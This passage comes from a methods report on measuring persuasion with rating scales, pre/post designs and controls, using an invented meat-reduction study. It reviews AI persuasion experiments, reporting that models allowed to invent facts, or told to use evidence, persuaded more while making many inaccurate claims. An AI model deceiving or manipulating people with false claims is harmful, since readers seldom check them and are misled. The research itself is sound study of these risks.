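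Asking three times makes it possible to separate error from real change. Suppose opinions drift gradually, so that a person's position at the third interview depends on the first only through the second. Random error lowers all three correlations between interviews by the same factor, while drift lowers the correlation between the first and third interviews twice over. In the simplest version of this method, which Heise published in 1969, the reliability is:

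$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r_{12} \times r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

If answers from consecutive interviews correlate at 0.60, and those from the first and third at 0.48, the question's reliability is (0.60 × 0.60) ÷ 0.48, or 0.75. A simple retest would have given 0.60, because real changes of opinion would have been counted as measurement error.

In *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, Antoun and Cernat (2026) applied a fuller version to household surveys of 341,506 respondents in seven countries. Factual questions, such as how many children live in the house, had an average reliability of about 0.94. Questions that asked people to assess their own health or satisfaction averaged about 0.77, and satisfaction with work 0.74. Alwin's earlier analysis of the US General Social Survey, which they cite, found lower reliability for non-factual questions, at 0.66 to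 0.68. Hout and Hastings (2016) found that 133 of 293 questions from the same American survey had a reliability above 0.70. They warn that the recession and the election of Barack Obama changed some answers in ways that can look like unreliability.

Researchers who have a longer scale for the same concept can also use the attenuation formula to estimate a single question's reliability. They assume that the question and the scale would correlate perfectly without measurement error. If the question correlates at 0.70 with a scale whose reliability is 0.90, its estimated reliability is 0.70² ÷ 0.90, or 0.54. Zhang and Colvin point out that this estimate is usually too low, because the question and the scale rarely measure exactly the same thing. Earlier work cited in *Psychological safety as a context-sensitive predictor of retention intentions* used this method for overall job satisfaction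 and got reliabilities from 0.45 to 0.69 for a single question.

Reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.65 are therefore reasonable, slightly pessimistic assumptions for the meat study. But they come from questions about jobs, health and politics, and people have had much longer to form a view of their job than of a text they read two minutes ago.

### Ordered options are not equal steps

The options of a Likert item are *ordinal*, meaning they have an order but not necessarily equal distances between them. Averaging the answers treats the step from 6 to 7 as the same size as the step from 4 to 5. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed 68 psychology articles with ordinal data, and according to *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, every article used methods that, like averaging, are meant for continuous measurements. The paper argues that this practice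 can produce false findings.

Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, show that the response options on a Likert item can cover unequal ranges of opinion. They analysed answers from 829 Americans on whether the government should fund stem-cell research. They estimated that "probably fund" covers a range 1.21 standard deviations wide, while "probably not fund" covers 0.61.

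A more serious problem arises when one argument divides readers more than another. Suppose nearly everyone finds the health argument quite persuasive, while the animal welfare argument delights some people and repels others. On an underlying scale with no limits, opinions of both arguments average 6, with a standard deviation of 1 for health and 2 for animal welfare. Each reader picks the nearest number from 1 to 7, so someone whose opinion is 9 has to answer 7, while someone whose opinion is 3 can still answer 3.

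| Answer | Health (SD 1) | Animal welfare (SD 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31% | 40% |
| 6 | 38% | 20% |
| 5 | 24% | 17% |
| 4 | 6% | 12% |
| 3 or lower | 1% | 11% |
| **Average** | **5.93** | **5.62** |

The scale caps the enthusiasts' ratings but not the critics', so the divisive argument gets a lower average. With 200 readers per argument, this difference would be statistically significant in an ordinary *t*-test about 70% of the time, although the true averages are equal. The argument with the higher true average can even get the lower observed one. If the true average for animal welfare were 6.2, its observed average would be 5.75, still below the health argument's 5.93.

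Reversals also occur in real data. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* reports an example from ratings of two films. The usual analysis strongly favoured one film, while an ordinal analysis strongly favoured the other and fitted the actual answers much better.

A researcher can spot the danger by looking at the full distribution of answers. In the table, the animal welfare argument has the lower average but more 7s, and its answers are more spread out. When the argument with the lower average gets more top scores, the averages alone are not a safe basis for choosing an argument.

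The remedy that both papers recommend is an *ordered probit model*. It assumes that each person has an underlying opinion on a continuous scale, that these opinions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that a row of thresholds divides the scale into the available answers. The probability of answer *k* is the share of the bell curve that lies between two thresholds:

$$P(\text{answer} = k) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_k - \mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1} - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

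Here τ*ₖ* is the threshold between answer *k* and the next one up, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of opinions in the group, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. For the top answer, the first term is 1. In the example, the threshold between 6 and 7 is 6.5, so the share who give the animal welfare argument a 7 is 1 − Φ((6.5 − 6) ÷ 2) = 1 − Φ(0.25), or 40%.

The researcher has only the percentages, so the software runs this calculation in reverse to estimate the opinions behind them. It looks for the thresholds, means and standard deviations that best reproduce the answers. This is possible because all groups share the same thresholds. Two groups with seven options provide twelve independent percentages. Once the researcher fixes one group's mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, only eight unknowns remain: the six thresholds and the other group's mean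 and standard deviation.

In the stem-cell data, Bürkner and Vuorre found that people with liberal religious beliefs were 0.31 standard deviations more favourable to funding than people with moderate beliefs. In an experiment, the corresponding figure would be a standardised effect on the underlying opinion.

The standard version of the model assumes that opinions are equally spread out in every group, which is false in the meat example. The researcher has to tell the software to estimate a separate spread for each group, and Bürkner and Vuorre give the code for this in the statistics program R. The model also assumes that all groups share the same thresholds, so its results will be inaccurate if an argument changes what people mean by a 6. Averaging several Likert items is no substitute for the model, according to Bürkner and Vuorre, because the average has the same distortions.

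How much this matters depends on where the answers lie. If both arguments had a true average of 4, the middle of the scale, their observed averages would also be 4, because the scale would cut off equal numbers at each end. The intentions in the meat study average between 3.5 and 3.9, so simple averages are probably fine. For the ratings, which average up to 5.1, they are more likely to mislead. Bürkner and Vuorre would use the ordinal model in both cases because, they argue, researchers have to fit it anyway to find out whether averages are good enough.

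### Ceilings

A *ceiling effect* occurs when many people are already at or near the top of the scale, leaving little or no room for their ratings to rise. Suppose an argument raises everyone's underlying opinion by half a point, and these opinions have a standard deviation of 1.5. The observed difference is 0.48 points if the control group's underlying average is 4, but only 0.35 if it is 6. An argument can therefore seem weak just because the researcher tested it on an issue where most people already agreed.

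A large share of 7s in the control group suggests a ceiling effect, often along with a smaller standard deviation in the treatment group. An ordered probit model can correct part of the distortion, but it can't recover much if nearly everyone gives the top answer. It is better to catch the problem in a pilot study and change the question. For example, "I intend to eat no meat on at least four days next week" leaves more room at the top of the scale than "I intend to eat less meat", which is easy to agree with. If the new question is too hard to agree with, though, most people would answer 1.

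### Agreeing by habit

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they see, a habit survey researchers call *acquiescence*. Suppose a tenth of the participants in the meat study answer 6 to everything. The average intention would rise from 3.5 to 3.75 in the control group and from 3.9 to 4.11 among those who read the health argument. Most of the distortion would cancel out when the researcher subtracts one average from the other, but the effect would still shrink from 0.40 to 0.36, because the argument can't change the habitual agreers' answers. Persuasion ratings have no control group to subtract, so none of the distortion cancels out.

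A single Likert item can't distinguish people who agree with the statement from people who tend to agree with any statement. Researchers can detect this habit by adding a statement with the opposite meaning and checking whether some people agree with both. On a 1 to 7 scale, someone who answers 6 to both "This argument is effective" and "This argument is ineffective" scores 6 on the first and, once the answer is reversed, 2 on the second, for a neutral average of 4.

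Thomas and colleagues included "ineffective" and "inappropriate" among their items as checks, along with instructions such as clicking the second option from the right. They removed participants who seemed to be answering at random. Researchers can also avoid asking people whether they agree with a statement. They can instead ask "How likely are you to eat less meat next month?", with answers from "not at all likely" to "extremely likely".

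### Personal styles of using the scale

A forced choice between arguments avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. Ratings can avoid it too if each person rates several arguments, because the researcher can then subtract each person's average. Someone who rates three arguments 6, 7 and 6 then has the same scores as someone who rates them 3, 4 and 3. This isn't possible in the meat study, where each person reads only one text. But random assignment spreads generous raters evenly across the groups, so they add noise without biasing the comparison between arguments.

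Correlations between two answers from the same person have no such protection. People who tend to choose high numbers will give a high rating and state a strong intention, so the two answers will correlate even if the argument had no effect on either. The attenuation formula enlarges this error because it treats the whole observed correlation as real. If personal style accounted for 0.10 of the observed correlation of 0.35, the corrected figure would be 0.40 rather than 0.56.

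Bergkvist and Rossiter looked for this kind of inflation in ratings of advertisements and brands. Correlations between questions in the same format were no higher than those between questions in different formats. That is reassuring, but at most 86 people rated each advertisement, too few to rule out inflation of 0.10.

### Vague wording

"Persuasive" could mean any of the three things that Thomas and colleagues found in their rating items: effectiveness (the message changes my behaviour), quality (it is accurate and trustworthy) and capability (it has the potential to change people).

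A message's rank can depend on which meaning of "persuasive" raters are asked about. A nutritionist's message recommending a calorie log came first of five for quality but fourth for effectiveness, though the top four were too close on effectiveness to separate statistically. The five messages did not differ detectably on capability. Answers to the single question "How persuasive is this message?" would have mixed quality, effectiveness and capability in unknown proportions.

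A bigger sample doesn't correct for people misunderstanding a question, and neither does a retest, because a person may misunderstand it the same way twice. The remedy is to decide which judgement the study needs, word the question accordingly, and then have a dozen people explain aloud what they took it to mean.

### Five options, seven options or 0 to 100

A scale with few options forces people to round their opinions, which adds a little error. For steps of width *w*, the variance of the rounding error is about *w*²/12. On a 0–100 scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 25, the cost is modest:

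| Format | Width of one step | Extra participants needed because of rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 options | 25 points | about 8% |
| 7 options | 16.7 points | about 4% |
| 0–100, answered in tens | 10 points | about 1% |
| 0–100, answered exactly | 1 point | almost none |

The third row is there because many people given a 0–100 scale choose round numbers such as 50 or 80. Going from five options to seven reduces the required sample by about 4%, whereas adding a second independent question to one with a reliability of 0.60 reduces it by 20%.

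The calculation assumes that people's opinions are precise enough to justify finer options, and the evidence on that is mixed. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, compared 96 attitude questions from American surveys and found that those with more options tended to be more reliable. Antoun and Cernat likewise estimated a reliability of about 0.81 for satisfaction questions with ten options and 0.75 for those with five or seven. But no country in their data used both ten-point and shorter scales. The ten-point scales came from Australia, Germany and Switzerland, and two of the countries with five-point scales, Russia and South Korea, also had lower reliability on other questions. Their statistical adjustment for country may not have fully separated the effect of scale length from differences between countries.

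Antoun and Cernat also cite later research in which attitude questions with fewer options were more reliable, perhaps because simple choices are easier to tell apart. Zhang and Colvin cite work that found no advantage for seven or ten options over five.

Seven labelled options are a sensible default for a rating. A 0–100 scale is more useful when the researcher expects small changes in opinion, since a person who moves from 62 to 66 would probably give the same answer twice on a seven-point scale. It still has a ceiling, because someone who starts at 100 can't go higher.

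### When one question is enough

Random error does the least harm of a single question's faults in a large experiment, though it is the best known. An error of 0.95 points per person adds only 0.07 points of uncertainty to the average of 200 people (0.95 ÷ √200). But a bias that raises every rating by half a point raises the average by half a point even with 200,000 people. A researcher with a large sample should therefore choose one clear question over four unclear ones.

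Bergkvist and Rossiter argue that one question is enough to measure what they call a doubly concrete concept, where everyone pictures the same object and understands the quality being judged in the same way. They had 92 business students look at advertisements for painkillers, coffee, pension plans and jeans, and tested how well attitudes to the advertisement predicted attitudes to the brand. The correlations were 0.80, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.65 with three questions for each attitude, and 0.74, 0.73, 0.60 and 0.68 with one.

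None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study was too small for that to mean much. The pension plan results came from 59 people, so a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.74. When Diamantopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2012, some single questions did as well as longer scales, but most did not.

Ang and Eisend (2018) brought much more data to the dispute in *Single versus Multiple Measurement of Attitudes*, which covers 189 advertising studies, most of them experiments, with nearly 40,000 participants. They ran 22 tests of whether the number of questions affected the size of the effects, and only one was significant, about what chance would produce. They conclude that one good question is enough to measure a doubly concrete concept.

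Ang and Eisend's tests were not very sensitive, however. In one comparison, the average effect was −0.22 in studies with a single question and 0.20 in studies with several, and even this gap was not significant. Theory predicts a far smaller difference. If single questions had a reliability of 0.70 and longer scales 0.90, an effect of 0.20 on a longer scale would be about 0.18 on a single question. Some of the underlying reviews had also corrected their effects for unreliability, which would hide the difference that Ang and Eisend were looking for. Their result makes it unlikely that single questions consistently distort effects by a large amount, but it doesn't rule out a small loss.

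Matthews and colleagues judged 75 of their 91 single questions to have very good or better evidence of validity overall. They also tested the common advice to use single questions only for narrow concepts, and found no link between how broad experts thought a concept was and how well its question performed. But a reliable question can still miss most of a broad concept. *Undergraduates' workplace learning in health sciences education* examined 29 single questions taken from longer scales. Twenty had a reliability above 0.70, but 27 captured less than half of the information in the full scale.

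By Bergkvist and Rossiter's standard, the meat study's question about intention is safer as a single item than its question about persuasiveness. Ang and Eisend give the intention to buy a product as a model example of a doubly concrete concept, and the intention to eat less meat next week is similar. "Persuasive" has at least three meanings, so there is a stronger case for adding questions to the persuasiveness rating.

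Even a question that seems clear can fail to measure what it is meant to. One of Matthews and colleagues' questions, about whether a workplace valued efficiency, correlated at just 0.03 with an established scale for the same concept. Researchers could not have detected this from a survey with only that question. Anyone who writes a new single item should first give it to a pilot group together with a longer scale.

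## Measuring how far an argument moves opinion

So far the meat study asks people how persuasive an argument is and what they intend to do, but not what they think. To measure attitude change, the researcher adds a question that participants answer before they read anything and again afterwards.

### Before, after and a control group

Suppose participants rate their support for a meat-free day in their canteen from 0 to 100. They then read their text and answer the same question again.

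| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health argument | 48 | 60 | +12 |
| Mustard (control) | 48 | 50 | +2 |

The argument's persuasive effect is the change in the treatment group minus the change in the control group:

$$\text{effect} = (60 - 48) - (50 - 48) = 10 \text{ points}$$

The control group moved by 2 points after reading about mustard, perhaps because the first question had got people thinking about their canteen. Without a control group, the researcher would have credited those 2 points to the argument.

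Both groups started at 48 here, but random assignment makes groups equal only on average. Suppose the health group had started at 51 and finished at 63. Comparing the final averages gives an effect of 13 points, and comparing the changes gives 10. Many researchers use regression instead, which subtracts only part of the 3-point starting difference, because some of it was due to chance and would have disappeared by the second question anyway. If the two answers correlate at 0.8 and are equally spread out, regression subtracts 2.4 points (0.8 × 3) and gives an effect of 10.6.

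### How many participants the first question saves

People's opinions about canteens already differ before they see an argument, and this variation makes a small effect hard to detect. The first answer predicts much of it. If the two answers have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the first answer by regression leaves 1 − *r*² of the variance in the second, while subtracting the first answer from the second leaves 2(1 − *r*). The table applies these formulas to an experiment that needs 392 people per group to detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations without a first question.

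| Correlation between the two answers | Variance left by regression | People per group | Variance left by subtraction | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 357 | 140% | 549 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 294 | 100% | 392 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 251 | 80% | 314 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 141 | 40% | 157 |

If people's first and second answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first answer by regression leaves 36% of the variance, so about a third of the sample gives the same precision. Subtracting the first answer from the second works almost as well at that correlation. Below 0.5, subtraction is less precise than ignoring the first answer, because it adds the random error of one answer to that of the other.

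Asking people's opinion before they read an argument improves the estimate of its effect less when the question is unreliable. Two answers to a question with a reliability of 0.60 will not correlate much above 0.60, unless people remember their first answer and repeat it. Averaging several questions makes the outcome less noisy and the first answer a better predictor of it.

### Whether asking first changes the answer

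Many researchers have avoided asking people's opinions before showing them the argument, because the first question might influence the second answer. Someone who has just rated her support at 30 may stay near 30 to look consistent, which would hide part of the effect. Or she may notice the repeated question, guess that the researcher wants her answer to change, and change it for that reason.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies. Asking the outcome question more than once tended to give the same results as asking it only at the end, but with much more precision. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, report that 83 peer-reviewed studies cited the paper in its first four years to justify asking more than once.

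A much larger test was less reassuring. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six political experiments on 13,163 American adults from three survey panels, and randomised whether people answered a question beforehand. Three of the experiments used the before-and-after design, giving nine comparisons across the three panels. The effect was smaller with a first question in all nine, and significantly so in three. On one panel, telling people that foreign aid takes about 1% of the federal budget raised support for it by 11.1 points on a 0–100 scale without a first question, but by 6.8 points with one.

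The simple average effect across the nine comparisons is 12.0 points without a first question and 9.0 with one, a loss of a quarter. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most studies, because they expect the gain in precision to outweigh the bias. Whether the gain outweighs the bias depends on the effect size and the sample size. The next table shows how far an estimate would typically be from the true effect, assuming a loss of a quarter, a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8.

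| True effect | People per group | Typical error, asking only afterwards | Typical error, asking before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 200 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 points | 200 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 points | 2,000 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Asking participants for their opinion before they see the argument is the better choice when a small study is looking for a small effect. In a study with thousands of people per group, random error is already low, so the bias from asking first matters more. Such a study can measure that bias for its own topic by asking only a random half of the participants beforehand. Asking first may still be justified because it is the only way to find out whether an argument moved opponents or supporters.

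Some researchers go further and give every participant both texts, asking for an opinion after each. But the first text may still be affecting people's opinions when they answer the second time. Suppose the health argument raises support by 10 points, and 6 of those points remain after people read about mustard. The first round of answers shows an effect of 10 and the second an effect of 4, so averaging them gives 7 instead of 10. Liu and Zhang show that the usual statistical check for such carry-over often misses it. They recommend that researchers argue from what they know about the subject that there is no carry-over, and report how much would overturn their result. This design suits persuasion experiments badly because a good argument about meat is meant to have a lasting effect on the reader.

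### Choosing the control group's task

The table compares four possible controls.

| What the control group gets | What the measured effect includes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The argument, plus any effect of reading or chatting at all |
| A text on an unrelated subject | The argument, plus any effect of chatting if the treatment is a conversation |
| A chat on an unrelated subject | The persuasive content of the conversation |
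| A static text arguing for the same position | Only what a conversation adds to a text |

A chat about an unrelated topic is the cleanest control for a persuasive conversation, but it may not be essential. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) gave one control group a six-turn chat about board games and another a short text about them. The two groups did not differ detectably on the main outcomes, so the researchers combined them. Chatting with a model about an unrelated topic apparently does little to change people's views on immigration.

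Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a different control in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). Participants rated their agreement with an undisputed fact, such as the freezing point of water, before and after reading an argument against it. Their ratings barely changed, which suggests that they were not answering at random or being persuaded by any argument they read. But this control doesn't show how far ratings drift on issues where people are unsure. Someone with a vague opinion about rules for space exploration may well rate their agreement 4 and then 5 without reading an argument in between, whereas few people would change their rating for the freezing point of water. The right control for drift is a group that answers the same question about space exploration twice and reads something unrelated in between.

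### Where people start

Drift is worst among people with extreme first answers. Some of those who put their support for a meat-free day at 20 really are at 20, while others are nearer 30 and happened to answer low. When they answer again, the bad luck mostly doesn't repeat itself, and their average rises. This is *regression to the mean*. If the two answers are equally spread out, the expected second answer is:

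$$\text{second answer} = \text{average} + r \times (\text{first answer} - \text{average})$$

If answers average 50 both times and the two sets have a correlation of 0.8, people who first answered 20 will average 26 the second time (50 + 0.8 × (20 − 50)), even if nobody has tried to persuade them. A researcher who recruits only opponents of meat-free days and has no control group would report those 6 points as persuasion. Supporters who started at 80 would average 74, which could look like a backlash. Comparing opponents who read the argument with opponents who read about mustard removes the problem, because this drift is the same in both groups.

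In the study by Argyle and colleagues, the model always argued against the participant's starting position. In studies like this, regression to the mean moves participants' ratings in the same direction as the argument, and only comparison with the control group can separate the two effects.

Starting positions also limit how far people can move. Suppose an argument closes a fifth of the distance between each person's answer and 100. Someone at 30 moves by 14 points and someone at 80 by only 4, so the same argument looks more than three times as effective among sceptics. Average effects are therefore not comparable between a study that argues against every participant's view and one that includes people who already agree. Reporting the effect separately for people who started out opposed is more informative.

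### Guessing what the researcher wants

A control group does not remove demand effects. A participant who has read 250 words in favour of a meat-free day and is then asked the same question again can easily guess what the researcher is looking for. If one participant in ten adds 20 points to their rating to be agreeable, the measured effect rises by 2 points.

The best-known evidence on whether participants give the answers they think researchers want is reassuring. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the treatment effects. Even paying people to answer in line with the hypothesis did not consistently produce a demand effect.

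The first of those results is weaker evidence than it looks, because telling people the hypothesis makes no difference if they have already guessed it. The payments are stronger evidence, since they gave people a reason to act on what they knew. But these were ordinary survey experiments, and a long conversation with an AI could affect people's answers in other ways. Someone who has spent nine minutes talking to a polite chatbot may have typed "fair point" several times, and may feel awkward about returning to her original answer. She may also treat the second question as a rating of the chatbot's performance.

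Differences between versions of a conversation are harder to attribute to demand effects than the overall effect is. If people were only being polite, a model that gave them facts should persuade them no more than one that told them stories, provided its aim was equally obvious. A more direct test would adapt Mummolo and Peterson's method to AI conversations by telling one random group that the researchers hope people will change their minds, and another that they hope people will hold firm. The difference between the effects in the two groups would show how much participants adjust their answers to please the researchers.

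### Anthropic's 2024 study

Anthropic's study became an early template for measuring AI persuasion. Durmus and colleagues chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as online content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. They wrote two opposing claims for each topic, 56 in all. One was that governments should regulate emotional AI companions.

Five Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim, under four instructions: to make a compelling case, to write as an expert in rhetoric, to use logical reasoning, or to persuade while free to invent facts and sources. For comparison, three people also wrote an argument for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. The study had 3,832 participants. Those who judged a claim rated their support for it from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read one argument in favour, and rated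 their support again. An argument's score was the average change among three readers.

Anthropic measured what this report calls attitude change. Nobody rated the arguments, although Anthropic describes the models as "rated" more or less persuasive. In both the smaller and larger model classes, each new generation changed opinions more than the last. Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, scored slightly below the human writers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

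Three readers are far too few to measure how persuasive a single argument is. If individual changes have a standard deviation of one point, an average of three has a standard error of 0.58, which is larger than most plausible differences between arguments. Comparisons between models are much more precise because each model wrote 224 arguments (56 claims × 4 instructions). A model's overall score therefore averages about 672 changes of opinion and has a standard error of roughly 0.04.

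Most readers' ratings either stayed the same or rose by one point. The authors suspect *anchoring*, in which people stay close to their first answer, and warn that some participants may have exaggerated their change of mind to seem persuadable. The coarse seven-point scale probably contributed too. These problems affect all the models alike, so they cast more doubt on the absolute size of the effects than on the ranking of the models. Although the study can show that one model persuades more than another, it is less able to show how much any of them persuades, because it had no control group that rated the same 56 claims twice and read nothing relevant.

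The instruction that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Logical reasoning and evidence also worked better than emotional and rhetorical language.

### "The levers of political persuasion"

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested conversations instead of single texts, and on a far larger scale. They ran three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 models and 707 political issues. The headline sample of 76,977 counts people once for each experiment they took part in, and there were 42,357 different participants.

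Participants first gave their opinion on one issue, such as whether Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions on a 0–100 scale: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second answer before averaging, which helps cancel out the habit of agreeing with everything. Participants then chatted with a model for two to ten turns and answered the same questions again. The average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most of the control group chatted with a model about neutral subjects, such as cats or working from home.

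More people dropped out of some conditions than others. In the second experiment, 4.9% of those assigned to GPT-4.5 left before the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Uneven dropout can make a model look more persuasive than it is, so the researchers repeated their analyses assuming that the conversation had no effect on people who left. They replaced each missing final answer with that person's first answer, and the main results hardly changed.

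The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what increased this.

| Change to the model or its instructions | Difference in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.6 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points |
| A second model picks the most promising reply (open models) | +2.3 points |
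| A second model picks the most promising reply (commercial models) | +0.6 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 points |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 points |

The first row covers model scale, the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. Among models the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Commercial models showed no reliable pattern, probably because companies differ in their *post-training*, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and differ only in post-training, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was about twice the gain expected from a tenfold increase in scale.

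The researchers also did post-training of their own, using 56,283 earlier conversations to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This increased the persuasiveness of open models, which anyone can download and modify, more than that of commercial ones. Training open models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion (+0.3 points).

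Personalisation made the models less than half a point more persuasive, a smaller gain than the debate about targeted political messages might suggest. The personalised models had access to a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in later experiments to age, party and other details. The sample was large enough to establish that the gain is real, which a study of a few hundred people could not have done.

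Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best of the eight persuasion strategies. It raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, which is the 27% increase given in the paper. Appealing to the person's moral values and listening at length before arguing, both strategies from political campaigning, did worse than the basic instruction. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves changed opinions, because the researchers randomised the strategies but not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or stay closer to the subject. Demand effects are possible too, since a model's aim is less obvious when it begins by listening.

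The extra claims were often wrong. The researchers used an AI model with web search to score 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, a lenient threshold for accuracy. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

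Falsehood itself did not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary evidence instruction but was no more persuasive. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's result with invented facts, because the two studies made different comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues compared invention with another instruction that produced plenty of facts, while Anthropic compared it with instructions that left more room for rhetoric. Both results would make sense if readers respond to specific factual claims and seldom check them.

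Finally, the researchers estimated how far the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training could move opinion. They trained a statistical model on part of the data and used it to predict which conversations in the rest would be most persuasive. Picking the best-performing combinations directly would have exaggerated the estimate, because some of them did well by luck (regression to the mean again). The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed, compared with 15.2 points for that group across all conversations. About 30% of the claims in the 500 conversations were inaccurate.

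### Conversation or static text

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. By this evidence, a conversation moves opinion roughly 50% more than a short message.

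Two other studies found no such advantage. Argyle and colleagues ran experiments on immigration (1,862 Americans) and school education (1,819 Americans). GPT-4 wrote a message, either general or adapted to the participant, or held a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly or helped people question their own views. Most of these treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the conversations did no better than the general message.

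Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes/no questions on Israeli policy before and after a conversation or some reading. A quarter of them discussed the questions with a GPT-4 chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, and they changed 19.2% of their answers. Another quarter read paragraphs written by a model and changed 18.4%. The rest talked with a person or read paragraphs written by a person, with similar results.

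The two percentages from the Hebrew study don't isolate the effect of persuasion, because every participant encountered somebody's opinion and the study doesn't show how many answers people would have changed without one. If they would have changed 12% anyway, for example, the effects would be about 7 and 6 points. The percentages also include people who moved away from the model's position. Participants did tend to switch more often when the chatbot had disagreed with them, which suggests some influence. But with 250 answers in each group, the difference between conversation and text has a margin of error of at least 7 points, so the study could easily have missed an advantage like the one in the British experiments.

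The American experiments are a more serious challenge, but they may not contradict the British ones either. If a text moves people by 3 points and a conversation is 50% more effective, the difference is 1.5 points, which is about the smallest that Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect.

The experiments also differed in content. In the American experiments, the texts and conversations made largely the same core arguments, and the least effective conversations were those in which the model was told not to introduce new arguments. In the British ones, some participants read a text that takes about a minute, while others had conversations that averaged nine minutes, in which a model could make many more claims. People may therefore have responded to the extra information rather than to the exchange itself. To separate the two, a researcher could have one group talk with the model and another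 read the transcript of somebody else's conversation. Both groups would see the same amount of argument, but only the first would get answers to its own objections.

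## Asking people what they intend to do

Someone can come to favour a meat-free day in the canteen without planning to eat any differently, so a researcher studying diets has to ask about plans as well as opinions. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) distinguishes intentions to reach a goal, such as getting fit, from intentions to do a particular thing, such as exercising five times a week. The invented study's item, "I intend to eat less meat", falls between the two because it names something to do, but not how much or by when.

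### Writing the question

The statement "In the next seven days I will eat no meat on at least three days" is much harder to misread than the question "How likely are you to change your behaviour?", although it is still ambiguous in a few ways. A lifelong vegetarian and a man who eats steak every night could both answer "not at all likely" to the question, for opposite reasons.

| Part of the question | What the researcher has to settle | Wording for the meat study |
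|---|---|---|
| Action | Eating, buying or ordering? | eat no |
| Object | Does chicken count? Does fish? | meat (including chicken but not fish) |
| Setting | Every meal, or only the canteen? | at any meal, at home or elsewhere |
| Time | When does the period start and end? | in the next seven days |
| Amount | How much is enough? | on at least three days |

If an argument moves someone from no meat-free days to two, her answer to the three-day item may not change. It is often better to ask "On how many of the next seven days do you intend to eat no meat?", with answers from 0 to 7. In a follow-up survey, researchers can then ask about the same seven days in the same units, which meets Ajzen's requirement that the question match the behaviour. Suppose people who read the health argument intend 3.1 meat-free days and the control group intends 2.5, and a week later the two groups report 2.6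 and 2.4. The argument added 0.6 days to people's plans and 0.2 days to their reported behaviour, so about a third of the planned change appeared in their reports.

A precise question can also be too narrow. A question about how many meat-free days people plan to have would miss a reader who decides to halve her portions of meat instead, so a researcher interested in how much meat people eat in total needs to ask about portions too.

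### Intending, expecting and being willing

An intention is a decision to do something, while an expectation is a prediction of what one will actually do, allowing for lapses. Willingness is being open to doing something if the occasion arises. A woman whose family expects a roast on Sundays may intend to eat no meat all week, expect to eat some on Sunday, and be willing to try a lentil curry that she has no plans to cook.

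| What the question measures | Wording |
|---|---|
| Intention | On how many of the next seven days do you intend to eat no meat? |
| Expectation | On how many of the next seven days do you think you will actually eat no meat? |
| Willingness | If your canteen served only a vegetarian main course one day next week, how willing would you be to eat it? |

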